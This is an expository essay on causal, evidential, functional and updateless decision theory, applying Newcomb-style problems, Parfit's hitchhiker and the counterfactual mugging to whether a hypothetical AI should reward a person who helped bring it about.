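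In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the problem to what CDT holds fixed. An agent can't causally affect the distant past or the laws of nature, so it seems she should treat both as settled. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle what she will do, leaving her no alternative to consider. Ahmed assumes that CDT holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary.

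Causal decision theorists can dispute this assumption. Cian Dorr argues that, in a deterministic world, the past would have been slightly different if people had acted differently. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz observes that a version of CDT built on such claims would agree with Ahmed about the bets. Ahmed objects that this version would rely on a kind of dependence that is not causal. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the usual method of judging what would have happened and proposes two ways to change it, one of which uses impossible worlds.

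Adam Elga, a causal decision theorist, doubts that such repairs can work. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, he considers an agent who is confident that certain deterministic laws hold and can endorse them by raising her hand. He argues that no theory based on supposing that one acts differently can both give the intuitive answer in this case and recommend taking both boxes in a related version of Newcomb's problem.

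These cases are a serious problem for CDT, and they make it less strange to treat a choice as bearing on the past. *Can you control the past?* makes a similar argument using two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. Whatever one writes on a whiteboard, the other writes too, even if they are light-years apart. But in all these cases the agent learns something by choosing. The bettor doesn't know whether P is true until she picks a bet. Once Bob has seen that Alice helped, he has no such uncertainty. So even if Ahmed's bets refute CDT, they give an EDT Bob no reason to pay.

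### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

Neal published a defence of CDT in August 2026. He tries to persuade one-boxers by moving in four steps from a case where nearly everyone accepts causal reasoning to Newcomb's problem.

Neal begins with the ordinary smoking lesion, which makes people want to smoke. Everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, and he suspects they agree because they see what causes what. He finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" to be their real reason.

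In the second case, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion affects how people decide. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, while people without it tend to follow a rule that recommends abstaining. Since everyone wants to smoke, the agent's desire doesn't indicate whether she has the lesion. Smoking is therefore new evidence of cancer, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He argues that if people who reason well turned out to get cancer more often than people who reason badly, few would try to protect themselves by reasoning badly.

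Eells and Ahmed both denied that a lesion could work this way. Eells thought that rational people would all use the correct rule, with or without the lesion. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so many of them must be making a mistake. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also have to increase smoking among people who had never heard of it, which it could not do by changing their views on decision theory. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone knows about the lesion.

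The third case has boxes but no individual predictions. A predictor has studied the people of Toronto. If most of them would take one box, she fills box B for every participant, and if most would take both, she leaves it empty for every participant. Participants know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. Someone who considers herself typical and starts with even odds will become 80% confident that the majority agrees with her, whatever she chooses:

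P(most take one | she takes one) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. But since the box is full for everyone or for no one, each participant who takes both leaves with $1,000 more than each who takes one. The "why aren't you rich?" argument, usually made against two-boxers, therefore favors them here.

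Neal's last case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor sorts people into groups and makes a separate prediction for each group. He argues that the agent's choice and the prediction are still connected only by common causes. Genes, upbringing or a popular book may have influenced both the agent and the people whose choices the predictor studied. Neal thinks an agent who knew exactly what these causes were would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, he concludes that the agent should take both boxes even without knowing which set is real.

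An evidential decision theorist can resist at two points. She can refuse to smoke in the second case, where Neal admits that he is relying on intuition. She can also say that moving from the third case to the fourth removes what made the third convincing, since one-boxers in the fourth do end up richer as a group. Ahmed has replied to an argument by John Pollock that is similar to the claim that knowing the causes would make no difference. In Pollock's argument, a genetic test reveals what the predictor relied on, so the agent's choice is evidence about the box only before the test. Ahmed says that she therefore faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in each.

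Neal adds that, in his second smoking case, EDT seems to recommend paying to find out about the lesion and then smoking whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. But EDT's formula seems to recommend against paying. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate, that box B is as likely to be full as empty, and that choosing to take a $500 test of what box B contains is no evidence about its contents. Taking one box without the test is worth $900,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth $500,500. An EDT agent would refuse the test even if it were free, for the same reason that Bob would rather not look. This is still an odd attitude to information, and Ahmed, in his reply, accepts the change of mind that produces it.

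Neal's argument matters for Bob because Alice might forecast his behavior much as the predictor with her groups does. Alice might know how a certain company builds its AIs and how earlier ones treated people who had helped them. If Neal is right, this kind of connection gives Bob no reason to adopt the policy worth 72, even while he doesn't know what Alice did. Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, because the agent might then be the simulation, in which case her choice could cause the prediction.

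## What timeless and functional decision theory tell each party

If Bob follows EDT, he loses his reason to reward Alice as soon as he learns that she helped. Under the logical decision theories, he can still have a reason, because they treat his choice as the output of his decision procedure, and Alice may have worked out that output before he existed.

### From TDT to FDT

Under TDT, an agent compares her options by imagining a different result for her whole computation, including in the mind of someone predicting her, rather than only a different act.

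Yudkowsky supported this with a thought experiment that he and Soares repeat. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast, a CDT agent gets the chance to bind herself to take one box. Before any cancer spreads in the smoking lesion problem, she gets the chance to bind herself not to smoke. She would accept the first offer because it makes the million much more likely. She would refuse the second because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without protecting herself from cancer. So even by CDT's standard, a predictor differs from a lesion in some way that matters for choice.

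Under UDT, an agent judges whole policies by the probabilities she had before her observations, instead of revising her beliefs and then picking an act. She can still respond to what she sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected that this standard would have him order an avocado sandwich because he once expected to prefer it, even after tasting both and finding that he prefers hummus. Abram Demski, who defends these theories, answered that the best policy by the old probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. That policy leads to hummus, just as revising one's beliefs would. The two methods recommend different choices in problems like the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where what the agent sees depends on a prediction of how she would respond to seeing it.

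Bob is in that position when he finds that Alice has helped. If he takes her help as given when he compares his options, he is choosing between 80 and 100, so he keeps his resources. Treating his choice as the output of a computation is therefore not enough to make him reward her; he also has to judge that output without taking her help as given.

FDT puts both changes into one rule. Demski understands its name as an umbrella term for this family of theories, and says that its vagueness was partly deliberate. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but in their paper's equations the agent chooses one act for one observation. The two versions give the same result for Bob, because he has something to decide only if he sees that Alice helped.

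### Two calculators

FDT relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one show 7336 can be almost sure that the other will too, even if they differ in design and no signal passes between them, because both results depend on the same function, addition.

Calculators don't need a shared causal history to agree. All calculators on Earth owe something to the same mathematicians, but if humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answers.

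A coincidental match between two things is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator shows, a different display would have led her to write something different. Her notes causally depend on the calculator, and Yudkowsky and Soares class causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. FDT therefore takes into account everything that CDT does, and also the other places where someone or something computes the same function.

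A predictor need not resemble what she predicts. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of the theory, gives the example of a person who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42. She has done the addition in her head, so her prediction and the calculator's answer both depend on addition. Similarly, if Alice reads Bob's code and correctly works out what he will do, her forecast and his later choice depend on the same function. A faulty circuit in the calculator, or a mistake by Alice in following the code, would weaken this link but not remove it.

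### The decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as an equation. In slightly simplified notation,

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a in A with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is her set of probabilities.
- G is a diagram of arrows that shows what depends on what, including which things depend on the output of a function.
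- A is the set of acts open to her, and a is one of them.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- do(…) means setting one item in the diagram to a chosen value and recalculating everything that the arrows lead to from there, while leaving the rest alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised this operation for reasoning about causes.

FDT(P, G, x) appears on the left as the act the agent ends up choosing, and on the right as a name, in her model of the world, for the result she has not yet reached. She can use the name without knowing the result, just as someone can write "the sum of these figures" before adding them.

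The other two theories fit the same pattern:

CDT: the act a with the highest E(V | do(act = a), x)

EDT: the act a with the highest E(V | act = a, x)

CDT and FDT both use Pearl's operation, but CDT applies it to the agent's physical act and FDT applies it to the output of her decision function. CDT's formula also holds the observation x fixed as a fact, while in FDT's formula x is an input to the decision function. An agent using FDT therefore asks what would follow if her function gave a certain output for x.

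In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, and from the forecast to box B. Setting the output to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes box B 99% likely to be empty. Each option therefore has the same value as under EDT, and the agent takes one box.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the output of the agent's decision procedure determines what both players do. So she compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and she cooperates.

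In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from the output of the agent's decision procedure to smoking, but none runs to cancer, because the lesion does not compute her decision. Her risk of cancer is the same whichever output she imagines, so she smokes for the pleasure it adds.

An FDT agent leaves the extra $1,000 even if, having thought the problem through, she is almost certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that box B is probably full only because her decision function returns "one box". To imagine herself taking both boxes, she has to imagine the function returning something else, and then the predictor would probably have left box B empty.

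Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theorists imagine something impossible when they hold the forecast fixed while the act changes. They compare this to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a journal, denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine her decision function returning "one box" as well. They hold the contents of box B fixed because nothing she does can affect them.

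### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the predictor did. Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to Bob's situation because the hitchhiker knows what the driver did. She is already safe in the city when she has to decide whether to pay the driver for rescuing her.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat dying in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000, compared with the $1,000 fare. If the agent knows whether she would pay once she reached the city, and the driver asks her, the driver judges her answer correctly 99% of the time and rescues her only if the driver thinks she would pay.

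| | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Reaches the city and pays $1,000 | Dies in the desert, losing $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Agent who would not pay | Dies in the desert, losing $1,000,000 | Reaches the city and pays nothing | $990,000 |

Before the driver decides, CDT, EDT and FDT all favour being an agent who would pay. If the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine without having bound herself to pay, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying.

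An FDT agent at the cash machine still compares the two rows of the table. The driver was trying to find out whether the agent's decision function outputs "pay" once she is safe in the city, and she is now computing that same output. If the output is "don't pay", the driver probably detected this and left her behind. She therefore pays, although she can see that she is already in the city.

At these prices, paying is the better policy if the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. Below that, an FDT agent would keep the money too, because paying would improve the agent's chance of a ride too little.

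Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent can see that she already has something worth a million dollars, which a predictor gave her because the predictor expected her to give up a thousand. Yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that morality may explain the difference, because someone who cheats the driver betrays a person who saved her life. A reader's certainty that Bob should reward Alice may also come from gratitude, but FDT has to give Bob a reason to reward her even if he feels no gratitude.

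The table below compares what the theories recommend, now including the hitchhiker's case. The entries for EDT assume the agent has no "tickle" to use as evidence, and those for Bob assume Alice's forecast is accurate.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
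| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Bob, before he knows whether Alice helped | Do not commit to a reward | Commit to a reward | Commit to a reward |
| Bob, after he sees that she helped | Keep his resources | Keep his resources | Reward her |

### What FDT tells Bob and Alice

Suppose Alice predicts Bob accurately and helps only if she expects a reward. Bob now exists and sees that she helped. Under FDT, he compares what would follow if his decision function's output in this situation were "reward her" with what would follow if it were "don't reward her."

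If the answer is "reward", Alice predicted it and helped, so Bob ends up with 100 − 20 = 80. If the answer is "keep", she predicted that and did not help, so he ends up with 0. Bob therefore pays the 20, even though he already has her help and would not lose it by keeping the 20.

With the less accurate forecast from the EDT example, the two answers are worth 72 and 10. Under FDT these figures stay the same after Bob has looked at the record of who helped, so he has no reason to avoid it. An AI could still have a reason to pay its helpers even if it learned who they were from human records before it ever considered whether to pay them.

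But if Alice would have helped whatever she expected from Bob, perhaps out of kindness, his decision made no difference to her, and FDT recommends that he keep his resources. Bob may therefore give nothing to the people with the best claim to his gratitude, while rewarding those who helped only because they expected a reward.

FDT changes much less for Alice. It counts effects, as CDT does, so her threshold is still 0.2.

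However, she should not think of herself as Bob's twin, as LessWrong's account suggests. If she models him accurately, she computes his decision function as well as her own, but the two govern different choices with different payoffs. His determines whether he rewards helpers, which she learns by studying it, while hers determines whether she helps. If she finds that he would keep his resources, FDT does not recommend helping him in the hope that this will make him someone who rewards helpers.

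It does give her a reason not to be someone who would help regardless. If Bob can tell that she would have helped without expecting a reward, he keeps his resources and she loses 10. If she helps only when she expects a reward, he has a reason to provide one. An Alice who follows CDT also helps only when she expects a reward.

### In what sense Bob controls the past

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT lets an agent affect the past, although Bob's calculation sounds as though he could reach back and make Alice help. An FDT agent knows that no signal travels from her choice to the earlier forecast. But when she imagines choosing differently, she also imagines that an accurate forecast of her choice would have been different.

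Controlling the past is different from changing it. Nobody can turn a past in which Alice refused into one in which she helped. In a deterministic world, nobody can change the future in that sense either, because only one future was ever going to happen. But people still say they control whether they will eat lunch, meaning that it depends on what they decide. Those who speak of controlling the past claim that some earlier events depend on our decisions in a similar way, even though our decisions don't cause them.

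The two identical programs that write on whiteboards light-years apart show why this claim is appealing and why it is odd. One program can put any message on the other's board by writing that message on its own. By the same reasoning, the other program controls the first. A defender of logical decision theories can avoid this puzzle by saying that the calculation the programs share determines what appears on both boards, and that neither program controls the other.

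In this description, Alice works out what Bob's decision function returns, and the result causes her to help. Years later, Bob's hardware computes the same function, and the result causes him to pay. Each computation affects only what happens after it, so no causation runs backwards in time. If Bob is instead taken to be the machine that starts running after Alice has acted, he controls only later events.

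This description also limits what Bob can influence. His decision function could not have affected anything before someone first worked out, at least roughly, what it would return. If Alice never did so, his answer could not have mattered to her before he decided. She need not have reproduced his whole mind, but she has to get right the part of his reasoning that determines whether he rewards her. Similarly, we can often tell that a friend will accept a fair trade without knowing what he will say over dinner.

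### Objections to paying at all

Some critics of FDT object to the part of the theory that leads Bob to give up his resources. If they are right, a rational Bob keeps his resources, and the bargain fails even if FDT is formulated better.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect it. Bob knows that Alice has helped, so by this principle he should keep his resources.

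To show how far FDT departs from the principle, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it, she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and put nothing in it otherwise. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted the agent would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

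CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for the right box. FDT recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb in it. FDT's reason is that if the agent's decision function returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

Demski accepts this recommendation. By the problem's figures, agents who take the left box do better than agents who take the right one in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at overwhelmingly good odds, since losing does not show that the bet was unwise. The arithmetic supports him, at least on average outcomes. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 nearly every time, so a policy of taking the left one does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

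But the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100, whereas a gambler who has lost cannot take back his stake. Demski would say that an agent who pays was never following the better policy. MacAskill would say that the merits of the policy no longer matter once the bomb is in front of her. This is the main disagreement, and people who disagree about Bomb will probably disagree about Bob too.

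Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it faced a different choice from the one the agent now faces. She can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake and take the right-hand box, which UDT also recommends. The objection has full force only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

Someone can refuse to burn in Bomb and still think that Bob should pay, depending on why they refuse. The predictor expected the agent to take the right box, so taking the left one would mean acting on a forecast that has visibly failed. If Bob rewards Alice, however, he does what she predicted, and the policy of rewarding her has worked as intended. Someone who objects to the left box only because the policy has already failed therefore has no objection to Bob's paying. Someone who relies on Guaranteed Payoffs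 has to reject both choices, though Bob loses only 20 by paying.

Some defenders of logical decision theories deny that these theories give up a guaranteed payoff in cases like the hitchhiker's. They argue that if the driver judged correctly, the agent cannot reach the city and then keep the money, so she cannot be turning that outcome down. This answer is consistent, but it requires her to treat leaving without paying as impossible while she stands at the cash machine with nobody to stop her. It also assumes that the forecast was correct, but in Bomb the forecast was wrong if the agent takes the left box.

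Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a blackmail case. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and she knows that nobody will blackmail her again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, because she has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept.

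### Whether FDT agents do better

Defenders of FDT usually answer that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which situations one compares. Once Alice has helped, a Bob who follows CDT has 100 and a Bob who follows FDT has 80. But if Alice forecasts well, she rarely helps Bobs who follow CDT. Averaged over all the situations each kind of Bob is likely to face, FDT brings 80 and CDT brings 0.

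An engineer who wanted to build a successful AI would care about the second comparison. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT, but he does not think this shows that each of their choices is rational. MacAskill draws a related distinction between judging acts and judging the procedures or characters that produce them. The best character to have can sometimes lead to an act that is not the best one available.

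Yudkowsky and Soares limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better, but they admit they cannot yet define fairness exactly. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control.

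Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT fails in a case where the predictor cannot be accused of rewarding irrationality. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Someone then offers him, for $1, a random coin that even Death cannot predict. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and letting the coin decide where he goes would give him an even chance of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say a CDT agent would turn the coin down, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so already thinks he has at least an even chance of surviving in one of the cities. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

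Schwarz proposes another way to get the advantages of FDT, which is to change what an agent wants rather than how she decides. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin, and a proud one who would rather be ruined along with her blackmailer than give in will refuse to pay. He suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings, and says that to build an agent that succeeds in our world, he would make it follow CDT and care about others.

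The same method would work if Bob's programmers had made him grateful enough to enjoy rewarding Alice, since she does not mind whether her reward comes from his values or his decision theory.

She doesn't need Bob to be rational either. If Schwarz and MacAskill are right and Bob reasons as they do, he keeps his resources, and she should not help. If they are right but Bob follows FDT anyway, he makes a mistake by giving her the 50, but she still gets it. Their objections therefore undermine the bargain only to the extent that a capable AI would come to agree with them.

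### Objections to FDT that leave the bargain open

Other objections concern how FDT is formulated. Even if they defeat the theory in its current form, Bob may still have a reason to pay.

MacAskill points out that a predictor can be accurate without computing anything like the agent's decision function. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the forecast as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast.

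Demski has some sympathy with this, but he is not sure that FDT should recommend one box when the prediction method is so crude. He also suggests that there may still be some link. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that it shaped how they and the agent decide. If the agent's decision were different, theirs might be too, though perhaps not by enough to change the forecast.

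For Bob, this objection concerns how Alice made her forecast. If she based it only on statistics about AI companies, FDT may give him no reason to reward her. EDT could still give him one, provided he commits before learning whether she helped.

MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates a lesion from a predictor. Imagine a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like an agent making forecasts. At some point a tiny change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one, which he finds implausible. A defender can answer that any theory based on expected utility switches its recommendation at some threshold. EDT does so in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. The defender needs a way to measure degrees of subjunctive dependence, so that the value of each option changes gradually even though the recommendation switches abruptly.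 Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence, but they give no general measure of it.

There may also be no fact about which function a physical system computes, which is a deeper difficulty for FDT. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in different notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is right. With enough freedom in interpreting physical systems, even part of the American economy might count as running Bob's decision function. Under FDT, he would then have to consider how the economy would have differed if he had chosen otherwise.

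Part of this worry has an answer, because the two calculators are connected however we read the minus sign. Anyone who knows what one shows can work out what the other shows. The example of the economy is harder, because FDT does not supply a rule for excluding far-fetched interpretations. But Bob's reason to pay does not depend on such borderline cases. If Alice has his code and works through it line by line, then on any sensible account of computation, she is computing his function.

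The last objection is that FDT requires agents to suppose mathematical impossibilities. If Bob's decision function returns "reward", asking what would follow if it returned "keep" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Their equation avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what, but they do not know how an agent could construct one.

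MacAskill argues that the obvious ways of making sense of such suppositions give the wrong results. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so a world where a simple sum came out differently might contain no atoms, and nothing of value. Schwarz raises three further problems:

- In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT returned "both boxes", box B would be empty, but it would also be full, and it would contain a round square.
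- An agent who supposes that the function returned something else, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, no longer has consistent probabilities. The mathematical results that Yudkowsky and Soares want to borrow from CDT require consistent ones.
- The supposition concerns a function in general, not an event at a particular time and place, and it is unclear what else should change with it. If Bob supposes that he would keep his resources from Alice, can he still assume that he would reward Carol, who comes later? If not, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of its advantages in another.

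Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians routinely reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. FDT agents need only a limited version of this skill, enough to judge how a forecast of their own choice would differ if the choice did. Demski takes the difficulty more seriously. He says it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. If physics is entirely mathematical, a CDT agent who imagines acting differently is also imagining that some mathematical fact is different. He adds that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself might more easily learn that it controls the copy's moves than that the two are causally independent.

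Bob may not need these suppositions. Schwarz asks why an agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. This is an ordinary supposition, because agents of both kinds could exist. Bob would ask what would have happened if he had been the kind of AI that keeps its resources. If Alice read his code, she would have seen that it was different and would not have helped. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicted her real function had predicted the other one instead. That extra step seems harmless if Alice made her forecast by reading Bob's code.

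Demski reaches the same choice by treating a problem like Bob's as a single-player game, in which the forecast is a chance event whose odds depend on the player's strategy. The best strategy for the whole game is to reward Alice, and working this out takes only ordinary probabilities. CDT instead requires the best move from each point in the game onwards, which is the backward induction that led Bob to keep his 20. In this version of the problem, the two approaches disagree about whether Bob should carry out the best strategy for the whole game or choose afresh once Alice has moved.

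## Whether an AI should pay for having been created

In the example so far, Bob exists whatever Alice does. Roko's argument needs a harder case, in which Alice's help makes Bob more likely to exist. By the time Bob can reward anyone, he already exists, which is what her help was meant to bring about.

Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of existing if Alice does nothing and a 51% chance if she helps. Existing is worth 10,000 to him and never existing is worth 0, and he still loses 20 if he rewards her. Alice reads his code correctly and helps only if he would reward her.

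| | Bob would reward Alice | Bob would keep his resources |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice does | Helps | Does not help |
| Chance that Bob exists | 51% | 50% |
| What he has if he exists | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Average, counting non-existence as 0 | 5,089.8 | 5,000 |

On average, counting the possibility that he is never created, Bob does better by 89.8 if he is an AI that would reward Alice. Once he exists, he does better by 20 if he keeps his resources. His choice therefore depends on whether he still counts that possibility when he knows that he exists.

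An AI that counts this possibility would give up as much as 196 for one extra percentage point in its chance of being created, but it would offer very little to a small donor. If Alice's gift had raised Bob's chance by only one in a million, he should give up no more than 0.02 to reward her.

Alice also has to allow for the chance that Bob never exists. Her chance of getting the reward of 50 is now at most 51%, so she should help only if she thinks the probability that Bob would reward her if he existed is more than 39%.

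Under EDT, Bob previously had a reason to commit to a reward as long as he had not seen the record of who helped. Here he loses that reason, even if he never looks at the record. Committing could still be evidence that Alice helped, but he valued her help only because it made him more likely to exist, and he already knows that he exists.

### The counterfactual mugging

Updating on an observation means ruling out the possibilities that conflict with it and adjusting the probabilities of the rest. An updateless agent, such as one who follows UDT, does not do this when judging a policy.

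The standard test of updatelessness comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A predictor known to be honest tells someone that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of this game, and she will never meet the predictor again.

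Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has one of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses her $100. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, to rule out the thought that she might be helping herself in another branch.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay the mugger, UDT recommends paying, and TDT has no clear answer. Someone who pays the mugger gets nothing in return, whereas the hitchhiker who pays her driver got the ride. Bob's position is closer to the hitchhiker's because he does exist, but in 50 of the 51 cases in which he can reward Alice, he would have existed without her help.

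Readers who discussed *Counterfactual Mugging* gave several reasons to pay. One asked people to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor told them it would have given them $10,000 if they had been willing to pay on tails. They would then wish they had been willing. Another, who worked on AI systems that remain stable when they modify themselves, said that any agent that refuses would rewrite itself to pay in such situations. An opponent replied that the game rewards a commitment made before the toss, but the predictor asks for the money afterwards.

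A later comment describes a variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, that provides a stronger argument for being updateless. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay on either result is certain to gain $9,900. Someone who updates on the result sees that paying now cannot earn her the prize, so she refuses either way and gets nothing.

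This argument does not apply to Bob's existence. In the variant, the person who refuses ends up poorer whichever way the coin lands, but whenever Bob exists, he is at least as rich if he refuses as if he pays. The only advantage of paying is that a Bob who pays is slightly more likely to exist.

### When to judge the policy

An updateless agent needs a set of starting probabilities by which to judge her policies. In the mugging, the obvious choice is what she believed just before the toss. Bob believed nothing before he existed, so the 50% in the example must come from somewhere else, such as Alice's estimate or a general view of which AIs people were likely to build.

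The starting point can change the answer. In the discussion of the mugging, a critic imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first. If a person expects to meet exactly one of the two, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second is below about a third. Bob would likewise have to consider everyone whose forecast of him affected his chance of existing. Alice may have helped because she expected him to reward her, but another donor may have expected the same and given less, preferring an AI that spends everything on people in need.

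An agent's initial probabilities might also leave out the possibility that it doesn't exist. According to one comment on the mugging, an agent built with probabilities and goals that cover only the world where the coin lands tails has no need to pay. Similarly, Bob's programmers might give him initial probabilities that already assume he is running. He could then follow UDT perfectly and still keep his resources.

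A participant in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) proposes a less arbitrary starting point. An agent should make itself updateless, but only relative to the probabilities it has at that time. It would then pay in any mugging whose coin it had not yet heard about when it made the change. But Bob cannot change himself before he exists, so by this standard he keeps his resources.

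Someone else in that discussion found it strange to call updating correct if nearly all agents who can modify themselves will have stopped doing it. This may be a good reason for Bob to judge his policies without using what he learns after his first day, but it doesn't justify ignoring the fact that he exists, because he has known that at every moment when he could have changed himself.

### Insurance against never existing

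Armstrong uses this limit to argue against all bargains that an agent would have to join before it exists. He compares them to insurance policies that always arrive too late.

An agent who expects to face a counterfactual mugging has a motive to change herself in advance, as she would before Newcomb's problem, because on average she gains by becoming someone who pays. But if she first hears of the mugging when the predictor tells her that the coin came up tails, she has nothing to gain by changing. She was lucky not to have committed herself earlier, and Armstrong sees no reason for her to do so now.

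Armstrong considers a version in which the predictor's question depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323 instead of on a coin. The agent doesn't know the answer at first, and she could commit to paying before she works it out. He thinks she should obviously do the multiplication first.

Most agents can avoid this difficulty by adopting a good policy early in life, but an agent that does not yet exist cannot adopt one. Armstrong imagines a predictor telling someone that she had an even chance of being born with completely different values that she finds stupid, and asking her to do something for those values now. A bargain between the two possible people might have benefited both before her birth, but from the first moment of her life, keeping it can only leave her worse off.

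Alice is a real person who read Bob's code, whereas the other party in Armstrong's example never existed. Armstrong's reasoning still applies to Bob, because it depends only on when an agent could first gain from a commitment. Bob loses 20 whether he commits himself on his first day or any later day.

Armstrong allows three exceptions:

- An agent may be unsure whether it is a simulation that someone is running before deciding whether to create the real one. Agreeing could then be profitable.
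- A large group of other agents may enforce such bargains. If they would impose a cost of more than 20 on an AI that does not repay its creators, even a CDT agent would pay.
- Worlds in which the agent never existed may be real, and it may care about what happens there.

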